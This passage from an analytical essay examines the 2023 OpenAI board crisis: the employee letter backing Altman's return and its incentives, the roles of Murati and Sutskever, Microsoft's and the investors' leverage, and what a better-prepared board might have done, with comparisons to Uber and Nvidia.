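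Altman also knew about the letter before the board received it. In overnight texts with Murati, the interim chief executive, he asked whether it was time to send it. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want his "hand on agi". The texts show that the two were discussing how to use the letter, so it was not just a spontaneous protest by staff, although they do not show that Altman wrote it or told anyone to sign it.

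The campaign probably made the revolt faster and larger, but it did not cause it, since the first researchers resigned on Friday evening, before Altman's advisers had much time to act.

### What a signature was worth

The letter is weak evidence of what employees thought of Altman's honesty. Suppose an engineer holds interests in OpenAI worth $1 million at the tender price and has an offer from Microsoft at her current salary. She gets the $1 million if Altman returns, but if he does not, her interests fall to $200,000 and she takes the Microsoft job. She is therefore $800,000 better off if he returns, whether or not she thinks he is honest.

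If her signature, one of more than 700, raises the chance of Altman's return by a tenth of a percentage point, signing is worth 0.001 × $800,000, or $800, to her. She risks almost nothing by signing, because she can still change her mind about leaving, and no board could punish 700 people for signing.

Refusing to sign is riskier for an employee than signing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Altman returns and, if he does, a 5% chance that being one of the few who did not sign costs her $100,000 in lost promotions or later sales. The expected cost is 0.5 × 0.05 × $100,000, or $2,500. Altogether, signing leaves her $3,300 better off.

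Now suppose she is certain that Altman lied to the board, and would pay $1 million of her own money to keep him out. Signing raises the chance of his return by 0.1 percentage points, which she counts as a loss of $1,000 (0.001 × $1 million), but she is still $2,300 better off if she signs. On these numbers, she should refuse only if keeping him out is worth more than $3.3 million to her. Without the fear of standing out, that threshold would be $800,000, so a small risk of punishment roughly quadruples it.

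Real people are less calculating than this, and some refuse to sign things they do not believe. The example also fits late signers better than early ones. Someone who signed when there were 50 names had more influence over the result and less protection if it went wrong, so early signatures are better evidence of conviction. But an employee could be quite sure that the board had behaved terribly and have no opinion on what Altman had told it about safety reviews.

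Murati and Sutskever had supplied most of the written case against Altman, but both signed the letter demanding his return. Neither has since said that the case was false.

### Murati between the two sides

Murati was the board's choice of chief executive that weekend, but she worked to reverse its decision to remove Altman. She moved to rehire him, texted him what the directors were saying in meetings he could not attend, and said she was "hoping Satya can help undo this". When Altman asked who would replace her, she called Shear a "rando twitch guy". On Monday morning she asked Nadella for a public statement of support that would bring the team together. She said it was very important not to lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind, run by Demis Hassabis, and Musk's xAI.

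Murati's name came first on the letter, and in a text to Microsoft's Kevin Scott she called it "our petition". The signers complained that the directors had produced no evidence, but hours earlier Murati had told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. She had also given Sutskever many of the screenshots in his memo. The other signers may have assumed that Murati, the interim chief executive, knew as little as they did.

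Toner testified at the trial that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the dismissal, and "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own conversations with the directors had helped to bring it about. Murati had told the board that she did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless it could "legitimize" its decision. Field quotes Toner as saying that Murati was waiting to see how the wind would blow. Toner thought Murati failed to see, "either willfully or not", that legitimizing the decision depended largely on her.

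If Murati had said that she had seen Altman mislead people, the staff would have had the explanation they were asking for, from someone they worked with every day. The same statement would have carried less weight from Toner, whom many of them had probably never met.

Murati says the board asked her for feedback and she told it what she was seeing. She has said that everything she shared was accurate and that she stands behind it. She testified that she had been asking Altman to lead clearly and not undermine her. On this account, she never asked the directors to dismiss him, and she had no duty to defend a decision she thought might destroy the company.

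The texts support her on the last point, since she repeatedly mentioned keeping the researchers together. They do not explain why she let her colleagues sign a letter accusing the board of having no evidence. Fear may have been one reason. According to a person who knew about the conversation, Altman told her that weekend that his allies were "going all out" and "finding bad things" to damage her reputation and those of others who had moved against him. Altman does not recall saying this.

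Toner's criticism also reflects badly on the directors, who appointed Murati to the most important job in their plan, evidently without a firm promise that she would defend it.

### Sutskever's reversal

Sutskever had badly misjudged his colleagues. He said in his deposition that he had not expected the staff to cheer Altman's removal or "to feel strongly either way". He defended the decision at a staff meeting on the Friday, but by Monday morning he had signed the letter and posted his apology. PYMNTS reported that he also wrote in the apology that he had never intended to harm OpenAI.

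Sutskever explained at the trial in May 2026, as he had in his deposition, that he had feared for the company's survival. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* quotes him as saying he felt he had put his life into OpenAI and "didn't want it to be destroyed". Altman's allies had also appealed to him in person. Brockman's wife, Anna, found him at the office and pleaded with him to reconsider, telling him, "You're a good person—you can fix this." Sutskever had officiated at the couple's wedding in 2019.

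Money may also have been a reason. Sutskever testified that he had not been concerned about losing his equity that weekend, but his lawyer told him not to answer when Musk's lawyer asked what it had been worth. His stake was very large, so it is hard to believe he never thought about losing it. But he had put it at risk a few days earlier by voting to dismiss Altman, and if he had been thinking mainly of his equity, he would probably have waited until the tender closed.

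Sutskever regretted the consequences of the dismissal, but not the accusation behind it. At the trial he still defended his support for the dismissal, saying that an environment in which executives lack correct information is not "conducive to reach any grand goal". Employees who read his apology in 2023 could not have known this. They saw one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman say he regretted it, and many must have taken that as a sign that the accusation was weak.

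The board kept its legal power after Sutskever changed sides. With Altman and Brockman gone, it had four members, and the other three were still a majority. On the Tuesday, The Irish Times reported that those three had not backed down.

### When staff can overrule a board

OpenAI's directors could keep the company's name, contracts and model files, but like any employer, they could not make anyone come to work. Most boards have little to fear from resignations because employees seldom leave all at once and few can expect to find equally good jobs within a week. At OpenAI, Microsoft had promised everyone a job. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, also tried to recruit the staff and offered to match their pay. The letter helped them act together because each person who signed could see how many others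 had.

For the letter to work, the directors also had to care whether OpenAI survived. Murati thought they did not, but either she was wrong or they changed their minds. Toner described the choice as either "Control Z", the keyboard shortcut for undoing a mistake, or "the company falls apart". A board willing to close the company could have ignored the letter. It might then have found out how many of the 747 signatories were bluffing, but even if only a quarter had left, OpenAI would have lost nearly 190 people, probably including many of the senior researchers.

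That week, the staff won only part of what they had demanded. Altman returned as chief executive, but D'Angelo stayed on the board, and the deal did not give Altman or Brockman their seats back. Altman regained his in March 2024. The employees could stop the directors from running OpenAI without Altman but could not choose who would supervise him.

It is hard to tell from the letter whether the staff used that power for the mission or for money, because someone who believed that OpenAI was the best hope for safe AI had as much reason to sign that Monday as someone who wanted to sell $1 million of equity. Their threat to move to Microsoft is more revealing, because it meant leaving a company controlled by a charity for one controlled by shareholders. Anyone who thought the charity's control was essential to the mission should have found that threat disturbing, even as a bluff, but very few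 employees seem to have been disturbed enough to refuse to sign.

The tender went ahead at $86 billion after Altman's return, and OpenAI later extended it to some former employees, according to The Fly. The benefit to the mission is less clear, because it depends on whether OpenAI under Altman was better for the world than a broken OpenAI with much of its staff at Microsoft. Sutskever thought so, and he may well have been right. But the employees also showed every later board that it could not dismiss Altman for misleading it without their agreement, even though most of them had no way of knowing whether he had misled the board.

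The staff also depended on the management they were defending. Vox reviewed exit documents in which OpenAI told a departing employee that he could not take part in future tenders unless he signed a general release. OpenAI apologised after the terms became public in 2024. Nobody has shown that these terms influenced the letter, but they illustrate how much an employee's wealth could depend on a good relationship with the company.

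## What power Microsoft and the investors had

The staff could threaten to leave OpenAI together because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Microsoft had no vote on who ran OpenAI and no seat on its board. But OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computing power, and Microsoft had a licence to use OpenAI's technology in its own products.

The fullest public account of the contracts is *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. The regulator opened an inquiry in December 2023 because it thought Microsoft might have gained control of OpenAI during the crisis. It found that Microsoft's voting rights under the January 2023 contract were limited to those that typically protect a financial investor.

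Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 contracts allowed it to appoint a director to the charity's board, but it never did, and the 2023 contract omitted this right. If a Microsoft director had been on the board in November 2023, the other directors could not have dismissed Altman by written consent without first removing that director too.

Microsoft also had a veto over some decisions. The technology news site GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, cites a June 2019 OpenAI memo that described the investors' right to approve "Major Decisions" such as a merger, a dissolution or a change of structure. Approval required a majority of the limited partners, weighted by contribution, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. GeekWire's account of the memo does not indicate that investors had a say in choosing the chief executive.

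### Money, computers and technology

By November 2023, Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI in three rounds. Judge Gonzalez Rogers described the terms in a January 2026 pre-trial ruling, available on FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

| Agreement | Investment | Initial cap on Microsoft's return | Main commercial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | Exclusive supply of cloud computing; exclusive right to commercialise one model for a year |
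| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | Wider rights to commercialise OpenAI's technology |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | Further rights to OpenAI's intellectual property |

The caps total $92 billion, about seven times what Microsoft invested, so Microsoft had a great deal to lose if OpenAI collapsed.

Microsoft had no obvious way to take back money it had already paid, but it could decline to invest more. OpenAI had faced this pressure before. According to Murati's 2022 notes, reported by GeekWire, the goal people at OpenAI cited most that year was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman told her they had to reach it to keep Microsoft investing. After dismissing Altman, the directors would have had to raise billions more from investors who were alarmed by the dismissal.

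OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computers was a more immediate problem. The company had to buy its computing from Microsoft and host all its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Fortune (2023) noted during the crisis that OpenAI trained and ran its models in Microsoft's data centres when GPUs, the chips that do this work, were scarce worldwide. Even a willing rival would have struggled to replace Microsoft within weeks.

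The day after the dismissal, Forbes reported that some investors hoped to make the directors' position "untenable" through a revolt by senior researchers, a lawsuit and the withholding of Microsoft's cloud credits, according to TechYes (2023). There is no public evidence that Microsoft threatened to cut OpenAI off. A cutoff would have hurt Microsoft too, because it used OpenAI's models in its own software and sold access to them. Nadella testified that Microsoft had taken a "massive dependency" on OpenAI and could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself (GeekWire). Still, the directors could not rule out a cutoff, and the CMA concluded that control of the computers gave Microsoft a way to put significant pressure on OpenAI.

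Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI could also sell products based on it. Microsoft could place 20 of its own engineers inside OpenAI. The licence excluded AGI, and GeekWire reports that the board could have cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved it. This gave the directors some leverage in theory, but to use it in November 2023 they would have had to argue that something like GPT-4 was AGI, and hardly anyone would have believed them.

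The licence made Microsoft a better place for OpenAI's staff to go than any other company, because they could probably have continued much of the same work there. Researchers who moved to Google would have had to leave their models behind. Nadella said publicly during the crisis that Microsoft had the data, the rights and the capability to continue even if OpenAI disappeared.

### The job offer

The CMA found that Microsoft had less than an hour's notice before the dismissal was announced publicly. GeekWire reports that Murati phoned Nadella and Kevin Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman, so Axios's figure of one minute's notice was probably too low. Scott wrote to colleagues that Murati sounded as if a truck had run her over.

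At 7:42 on Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman, who was on a call with the board, that he had "one idea". That evening he sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Altman replied "kk". Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "Responsible Artificial Intelligence"), and could file them when the Washington Secretary of State's office opened on Monday. Microsoft could then put money into the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed", Smith wrote.

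Altman therefore went into Sunday's talks with the board knowing that Microsoft could hire him and his team. Nadella had made that possible, so he was hardly neutral, although the press described him as the mediator.

Nadella announced the hiring of Altman and Brockman at 11:53 on Sunday night. Microsoft did not publicly confirm its offer to all OpenAI staff until Scott posted about it at 6:31 on Tuesday morning, after nearly all of them had signed the letter. Most signers must have relied on what colleagues or Altman's circle told them about the offer.

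### Whether Microsoft could have absorbed OpenAI

Nadella confirmed in his deposition that Microsoft had estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, covering their pay and replacing the unvested equity they would lose by leaving. That was nearly twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI, and averages about $32 million for each of the 770 employees. Since many of them had far smaller packages, much of the money would presumably have gone to a few senior people.

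Microsoft could afford to hire OpenAI's staff, since $25 billion was about a tenth of its revenue in the 2024 financial year. It also had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology. But many employees did not want to work at Microsoft, and the move would have damaged its existing investment. Fortune pointed out at the time that OpenAI might be unable to meet its obligations to Microsoft without its staff. Nadella said in his deposition that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing". He said the worst outcome would have been the staff leaving for Microsoft's competitors.

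His ranking explains why the offer was credible even though Microsoft preferred Altman to return to OpenAI. If the directors had refused to reinstate Altman and the staff had resigned, Microsoft would have hired the employees rather than let Google or xAI hire them.

The offer also made the employees' threat more believable. The engineer in the earlier example would lose nothing by leaving if Microsoft matched her salary and replaced her equity. It is unclear how many employees expected those terms when they signed.

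The directors took Microsoft's offer seriously. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. Toner said it made the threat of a mass departure much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Her testimony is strong evidence of the offer's effect because she was one of the directors it put pressure on. But she also had a reason to stress Microsoft's role, since it makes the directors' retreat look less like a lack of courage.

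Microsoft had most of what it needed to carry out its plan to hire OpenAI's researchers, but the plan was effective as a threat. Absorbing several hundred researchers, some of them unwilling, would have taken months and might have gone badly. OpenAI would have lost them even if it had.

### Thrive, Sequoia and the other investors

Microsoft was working with two other investors, the investment firms Thrive Capital and Tiger Global, to try to bring Altman back, according to a Bloomberg story in The Japan Times (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that by Sunday the investors were considering new directors, including Bret Taylor. A Financial Times article reposted by Today in the Markets reported that one leading investor was confident of removing the board before the weekend ended.

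No investor had the legal right to do that. Most of the venture firms had bought in through a $300 million tender offer in April 2023, which valued OpenAI at $29 billion (Mathews, 2023, *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*). They received a share of future profits, but no control. The next tender offer, at an $86 billion valuation, would have nearly tripled the value of their holdings in about seven months, so they badly wanted OpenAI to survive.

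The venture firms could refuse to put in more money, as Thrive did when it put its tender offer on hold. They could also back a rival. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, said he would have been willing to fund a new company led by Altman and Brockman. Microsoft closed off that option when it announced that it would hire both men. The announcement also left the venture firms worse off than Microsoft if the directors refused to reinstate Altman, because Microsoft would get the researchers while the firms kept their stakes in a company that had lost them.

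Some of the firms considered suing the directors, but Mathews reported that it was unclear what they would allege. Shareholders in an ordinary company might accuse its directors of breaching their duties to shareholders, but OpenAI's investors would have found this very difficult because the charity's directors owed them no such duties. The investors could have sued for breach of contract only if the dismissal broke a promise in their investment agreements, and nobody has pointed to one.

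The remaining option was to argue that the directors had betrayed the charity. According to Judge Gonzalez Rogers's ruling, such a case can be brought by a state attorney general, a trustee, or someone with a "special interest" in the charity's assets. She allowed Musk to sue because he had donated money for a charitable purpose. The venture firms had paid for a share of profits, so it would have been hard to call them donors.

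Even if a court had let the investors sue, their financial losses would not have proved that the directors had abandoned the mission. Their best argument would have been that the directors harmed the charity by acting hastily and without a proper inquiry. But the power to bring that claim lay mainly with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who did not have to act as quickly as the investors wanted.

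Even a weak lawsuit could have frightened Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, who might have faced years of legal bills and questioning over a decision that brought them no personal profit. But a lawsuit could hardly have reinstated Altman before the staff left, so the investors' threat to sue probably mattered less than Microsoft's offer to hire the staff.

### Whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit described OpenAI as a "de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune (2024)). His lawyer Marc Toberoff argued that Microsoft had been instrumental in Altman's return and in choosing the new board. Musk's side also had notes from an October 2020 meeting where Microsoft executives said they were "effectively owning" something, apparently OpenAI. In February 2022 Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft that aimed, among other things, to remove the nonprofit from formal control.

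Judge Gonzalez Rogers cited these documents in January 2026 when she allowed a trial on Musk's claim that Microsoft had aided a breach of duty. She found that a jury could reasonably infer that Microsoft knew of the alleged breach, but she did not decide whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

Nadella told the jury that he was protecting a partner and Microsoft's customers, and he denied demanding Altman's reinstatement (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He testified that he had hoped to keep the staff from starting a new company or joining Google or xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). He said his remark about being below, above and around OpenAI referred to the technology and was meant to reassure customers that their services would continue. He also said that Microsoft could have done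 nothing if the board had ignored its comments on candidate directors (The American Bazaar).

Microsoft won without the jury choosing between these accounts, helped by a September 2020 tweet in which Musk said OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Microsoft's lawyers used the tweet to show that he had known enough to sue years earlier. The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) reports that they ended their closing argument with "Just remember the tweet".

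The CMA's decision is better evidence because the regulator had no stake in the result and could demand internal documents. The CMA distinguished "material influence", which includes the ability to block some policies, from "de facto control", the ability to determine a company's policy. It concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI but did not control it. It found that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in November 2023. Microsoft had little direct contact with the directors, and OpenAI's own staff and executives organised the letter. But Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support.

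The decision is limited evidence about the crisis because the CMA was asking whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI's commercial policy in March 2025, after the two companies had loosened their contracts. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that important terms changed during the inquiry. Microsoft conceded that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but this carried little risk because the CMA could no longer review an acquisition of influence from that long ago. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence.

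Musk's lawyers were right that Microsoft had far more power than its voting rights gave it. By offering jobs to OpenAI's staff, it could make keeping Altman out much more damaging to OpenAI without giving the directors orders. But Microsoft could not have done this alone. If most of the employees had been content to work for Shear, OpenAI would have lost only two executives and perhaps a few dozen researchers to the offer.

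Nadella's explanation is also mostly believable. A chief executive protecting customers and a $13 billion investment would have done much the same as one who wanted to control OpenAI. The charity had made itself dependent on the cooperation of its largest investor, which owed its duties to its own shareholders.

### What a different contract could have changed

OpenAI could have reduced its dependence on Microsoft's computers by contract. In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right to supply most new computing capacity for a right of first refusal, which required OpenAI to offer it the business first. In 2026 the two companies agreed that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider. The directors would have had less reason to fear a cut-off in 2023 if OpenAI had already had a second large supplier, or a guarantee of service through any change of chief executive.

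The technology licence would have been harder to fix. The 2026 agreement also made it non-exclusive, but a non-exclusive licence would still have let researchers who left OpenAI for Microsoft use OpenAI's models. OpenAI would have needed a clause that suspended the licence, or narrowed it to existing products, if Microsoft hired a large part of OpenAI's staff. Microsoft would probably have resisted, since it wanted the licence partly as insurance against a collapse at OpenAI.

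OpenAI could also have asked Microsoft to promise not to recruit its staff for a year or so. Such promises are hard to defend under American competition law and California employment law, although a narrow one might be lawful as part of a genuine joint project. Google, xAI and Salesforce would still have been free to recruit OpenAI's staff.

Any of these terms might have cost OpenAI money. Nadella testified that nobody else had been willing to risk funding it, and OpenAI does not seem to have bargained very hard. During the 2021 negotiations, Altman told Microsoft that he was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and wanted to make Microsoft a lot of money quickly. A stricter contract could have protected OpenAI's computers and made Microsoft less attractive to OpenAI's researchers, but the directors would still have needed someone to pay for the next model and enough of the staff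 to build it.

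## Whether a better-run removal would have held

Nadella and Achiam thought the directors had handled the dismissal badly, and more capable directors might have made it last. Tallarita's argument implies that skill would not have helped for long, because the money and the staff would have followed Altman. Critics usually fault the board for giving no specific public explanation, completing no outside inquiry, barely warning Microsoft, and having no committed successor and no plan for the staff.

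### What the directors planned

The directors' plan depended on Murati. China Entrepreneur magazine's *How did a CEO removed for "lack of trust" return to the boardroom?* (2026), summarising Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, reports that they believed she already ran much of the company from day to day, and that OpenAI's reputation would attract an excellent permanent successor. In this account, they had also considered milder steps. Toner suggested setting Altman specific goals and reviewing his performance after twelve months, but Sutskever thought Altman would meet them and go on managing people in the same way.

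On the evening of 16 November, the directors told Murati by video that they were dismissing Altman. She agreed to serve as interim chief executive and said she was confident she could explain the change to the other executives and to Microsoft.

Altman also seemed cooperative at first. When the directors told him he was being removed, he asked, "How can I help?" He agreed to support an interim chief executive, as they requested, but changed his mind within hours. This account comes from *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 25 people that also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

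Companies often give a departing chief executive money or a respectful announcement in return for a signed promise to cooperate. There is no sign that OpenAI's directors offered Altman anything. In a text to Murati that weekend, which Field quotes, he said he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps", though he worried that the directors were preparing "crazy lawsuits" against him. He already knew that Microsoft could hire him, so his willingness to leave was less of a concession than it sounds. A settlement would have been easier to reach on the Friday, before he had another offer.

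### The directors' silence

OpenAI's outside lawyer advised the directors to limit what they said publicly about the dismissal. They were almost as guarded in private.

At a staff meeting about two hours after the announcement, Murati read out a question asking whether a specific incident had led to the decision. Sutskever said he could not disclose details. That afternoon the directors joined a call with about 15 executives and said Altman had lied to the board, but that they couldn't elaborate for legal reasons. One employee shouted that this was "a coup."

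Nadella could not get a clear explanation either. He phoned Murati, who had no answers, and then D'Angelo, who said no when asked whether Altman had done anything nefarious and otherwise spoke in generalities. On Saturday Lightcap told the staff that the cause was a "breakdown in communication", as Fortune (2023) reported. These explanations were hard to reconcile with the claim that Altman had lied.

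The lawyer's advice was understandable, because publicly calling a chief executive a liar can lead to a defamation suit, and even a weak suit is expensive. But truth is a defence, and American law generally gives some protection to statements made without malice to people with a legitimate interest in the matter. So the directors could probably have told the 15 executives much more than they told the public.

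They also wanted to protect Murati. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Keach Hagey's reporting, the directors felt unable to disclose that much of their information came from her. This explains why they did not publish her screenshots, but they had other evidence. They knew first-hand that Altman had not told them about ChatGPT's launch or his control of the Startup Fund. Toner had checked the GPT-4 approvals herself, and McCauley could say that Altman had misquoted her. They could have described all four incidents on the Friday without mentioning Murati.

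The directors also had no single incident that justified the decision. Sutskever himself thought none of the evidence was decisive, according to China Entrepreneur. A list of four incidents might have disappointed employees who expected fraud, and Altman could have answered each one, for example by saying he held the fund for tax reasons. But his allies would then have been arguing over details instead of asking why the directors had given none.

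Some evidence suggests that an explanation would have helped. When the executives threatened to quit, they told the directors to explain themselves or resign. Lopatto and Field report that Murati later testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been transparent. According to the Financial Times's *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI was ‘amateur city’*, Nadella agreed at the trial that a lack of candour would be grounds to dismiss a chief executive, but he complained about the missing details.

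Murati and Sutskever knew more about the case against Altman than anyone else on the staff, and both signed the letter demanding his return. By Monday they thought OpenAI would not survive without him, and no account of what he had said about safety reviews would have changed their minds. An explanation could have worked only if the board had given it before people reached that conclusion, probably on Friday afternoon.

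### An inquiry before the vote

An outside law firm's findings would have given the directors evidence to show people who asked for it, and the firm could have described Murati's complaints without naming her. The directors ruled this out because they feared that Altman would hear of an inquiry and stop them. He probably would have heard of one. The inquiry that the replacement board later commissioned lasted until March 2024, and nobody could have interviewed OpenAI's executives for weeks without Altman noticing.

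If the directors had waited until January to vote, employees would have had less to lose from Altman's removal. The tender offer was due to close in early December, so many of them would already have had their money, and Thrive could no longer have made the payout depend on his return. They would still have wanted to protect the interests they had not sold.

The delay would have created its own problem, because Thrive would have been buying at an $86 billion valuation while the directors were secretly deciding whether to dismiss the chief executive. If they had dismissed him, Thrive could have accused OpenAI of hiding information any buyer would want. To avoid that, the directors would have had to warn Thrive, which had close ties to Altman, or postpone the tender and explain why.

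### Advance word to Microsoft

The directors gave Microsoft only minutes' notice for much the same reason. They feared that Altman would turn his network against them, and Nadella was one of the most powerful people in it.

At first Microsoft did not publicly oppose the board. It said it was committed to Murati and her team, and Nadella's main concern was to keep the researchers working on models that Microsoft used. If D'Angelo had called Nadella on Friday morning with dates and documents, and Murati had told him she could keep the team together, he might have stayed neutral for a few days. Instead he became confident that Altman had not committed malfeasance, and by Saturday he was using Microsoft's influence to support Altman.

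Earlier notice alone would have achieved little. If Nadella had heard the same generalities on Thursday, he would only have had another day to call Altman.

Even if Microsoft had stayed neutral, Altman would have had other ways to fight his removal. Fortune reported that he and Brockman spent Friday night planning a new AI company and discussing which former colleagues to include. But a start-up would have needed to raise money and find scarce computing power, and it would have had no right to use OpenAI's models. Although some researchers would have joined anyway, promising everyone a job by Monday would have been much harder, so the directors would have gained time.

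### A successor and the staff

The directors relied on Murati both as a confidential source and as Altman's replacement, and the two roles conflicted. She needed the directors to keep quiet about what she had told them, but she also needed to tell her colleagues why Altman had gone, and her own experience was the most persuasive part of the explanation. The directors seem not to have resolved this conflict with her before the vote.

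The directors may not have told Murati why they had dismissed Altman when they asked her to take over. Mowshowitz reports that they didn't, which fits her having no answers for Nadella on the Friday. Her texts show that they had explained their reasons to her by Sunday night. She could have guessed many of them earlier, since she had supplied much of the evidence, but she may not have realised how much the directors relied on it.

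On Saturday Murati joined Altman's supporters at his house and told the directors that she could no longer serve. McCauley testified that Murati got cold feet after the employees revolted, according to a summary in *Near-Merger with Anthropic Revealed*.

Relying on Murati without a firm commitment from her was probably the directors' most damaging mistake. One frank conversation on Thursday would have shown them whether she would defend the decision in public. If she had refused, they could have waited and looked for someone else.

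The directors also had no plan for the staff, presumably because Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly about Altman's removal. They could have briefed a few senior researchers just before the announcement and prepared answers about pay and the tender. But Thrive controlled the tender money, and the directors could not make it buy employees' shares. They also could not have matched Microsoft, which estimated that hiring the team would cost roughly $25 billion. By Tuesday they were "prepared to test employees' willingness to quit", according to a person The Irish Times quoted, and they had almost no other option.

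### Emmett Shear

The directors' position weakened quickly. Customers were considering rival suppliers, and Google was trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers. D'Angelo and McCauley phoned Altman just before eight on Saturday morning, less than a day after dismissing him, to ask him to help stabilise the company, and he learned from the call how badly they needed him.

The board wanted new directors who could control Altman if he came back, and another interim chief executive in case the talks failed. On Sunday evening, with no agreement on new directors, it chose Emmett Shear, who had stepped down as chief executive of Twitch in March. Shear said in a statement, printed in Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023), that he felt he had "a duty to help" if he could.

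Shear might have suited a charity worried about dangerous technology. He had publicly supported slowing AI development, according to Axios' *Who is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's new interim CEO after Altman's ouster* (2023). This gave many employees a reason to distrust him, especially when Altman's allies were blaming the dismissal on people who feared AI. Shear said that the directors had not removed Altman over a disagreement about safety, so they must have told him something about their reasons. When he held a staff meeting at OpenAI's offices that night, only about a dozen people came. Others posted middle-finger emojis in the company Slack channel.

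Shear planned to spend his first 30 days commissioning an independent investigation, reforming the management team and making further changes as he learned more. He was ready to push for "significant governance changes if necessary", according to Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe*. The plan was sensible, but it required staff to wait a month, which they were not prepared to do.

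Horetski, in *Emmett Shear threatening to leave OpenAI*, relayed reports that Shear, too, soon wanted evidence and would leave unless the directors could show what Altman had done wrong. BusinessDay, citing Bloomberg, reported that Shear had joined the talks on Altman's return less than 48 hours into the job. When the directors agreed to take Altman back, Shear wrote that he was "deeply pleased by this result" (Chloe Taylor, Fortune, 2023).

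Shear's threat is good evidence that the directors' silence did harm. He had known Altman since they were both in Y Combinator's first group of founders, but he apparently had no financial stake in the tender offer, and the directors had picked him themselves. If they could not satisfy him, they had little hope of satisfying an engineer with $1 million at stake. It is hard to see what they gained by withholding evidence from Shear, their own chief executive, when they could have shown it to him in confidence.

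### The talks with Anthropic

Over the same weekend, the directors briefly discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have led the combined company. Sutskever recalled one call among the directors and another with Anthropic's leaders, who were excited by the idea. Practical obstacles ended the talks, and Marketing AI Institute suggests these probably included both companies' complicated agreements with investors.

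Accounts differ on who began the talks. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*, OpenAI's directors did. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. After his deposition became public, Toner wrote that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen". She also disputed his recollection that the other directors supported a merger.

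Toner's denial does not contradict The Information, because D'Angelo or McCauley could have made the approach. She and Sutskever disagree about how the other directors felt, but perhaps less than it seems. AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"* reports that at the trial she called making Amodei chief executive "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Sutskever hated the idea and could easily have mistaken willingness to consider it for support.

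A merger would have given the directors an experienced chief executive with a large research team of his own, but it would have taken months and needed the cooperation of investors who wanted Altman back. Amodei and several colleagues had left OpenAI in 2020 to start a competitor, so many employees would have seen the merger as a surrender to a rival and found Microsoft's offer even more attractive. The talks mainly show how few candidates the directors had after Murati withdrew.

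### Uber and Nvidia

Boards sometimes remove powerful founders permanently. Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder, resigned as chief executive in June 2017 after five large investors, who together held about 40% of the shareholders' votes, demanded it. Unlike OpenAI's staff, Uber's employees knew the reasons. A former engineer had published an account of sexual harassment at the company that February, and a law firm had finished an inquiry into Uber's culture shortly before he resigned.

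More than 1,000 of Uber's 12,000-plus employees signed a petition to bring Kalanick back. Many of the others may have thought their shares would be worth more without him, because the scandals were hurting the company and delaying a stock-market listing. He kept his seat on the board until the end of 2019 but never ran Uber again. The people with money at stake in Uber wanted him out, whereas those with money at stake in OpenAI wanted Altman back.

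Jensen Huang resigned as president, chief executive and director of the chipmaker Nvidia on 12 November 2026, and the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. China Entrepreneur reported that Nvidia gave no reason. The board began looking for a permanent successor inside and outside the company, but reinstated Huang less than two weeks after he left.

Nvidia's directors could change their minds more easily than OpenAI's. Their announcement made no accusation against Huang, so they had nothing to withdraw when he came back. OpenAI's directors had said publicly that they could not rely on what Altman said, and nothing over the weekend had restored their trust. Nvidia's directors also answered to shareholders and had no charitable mission to weigh against having Huang back.

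These are only two cases, and both men resigned, at least formally. Still, Uber's experience suggests that giving public reasons and completing an inquiry can make a departure last when investors support it. No OpenAI board could have counted on that support, because its duty to the mission might require it to act against investors' wishes.

### What any board would have faced

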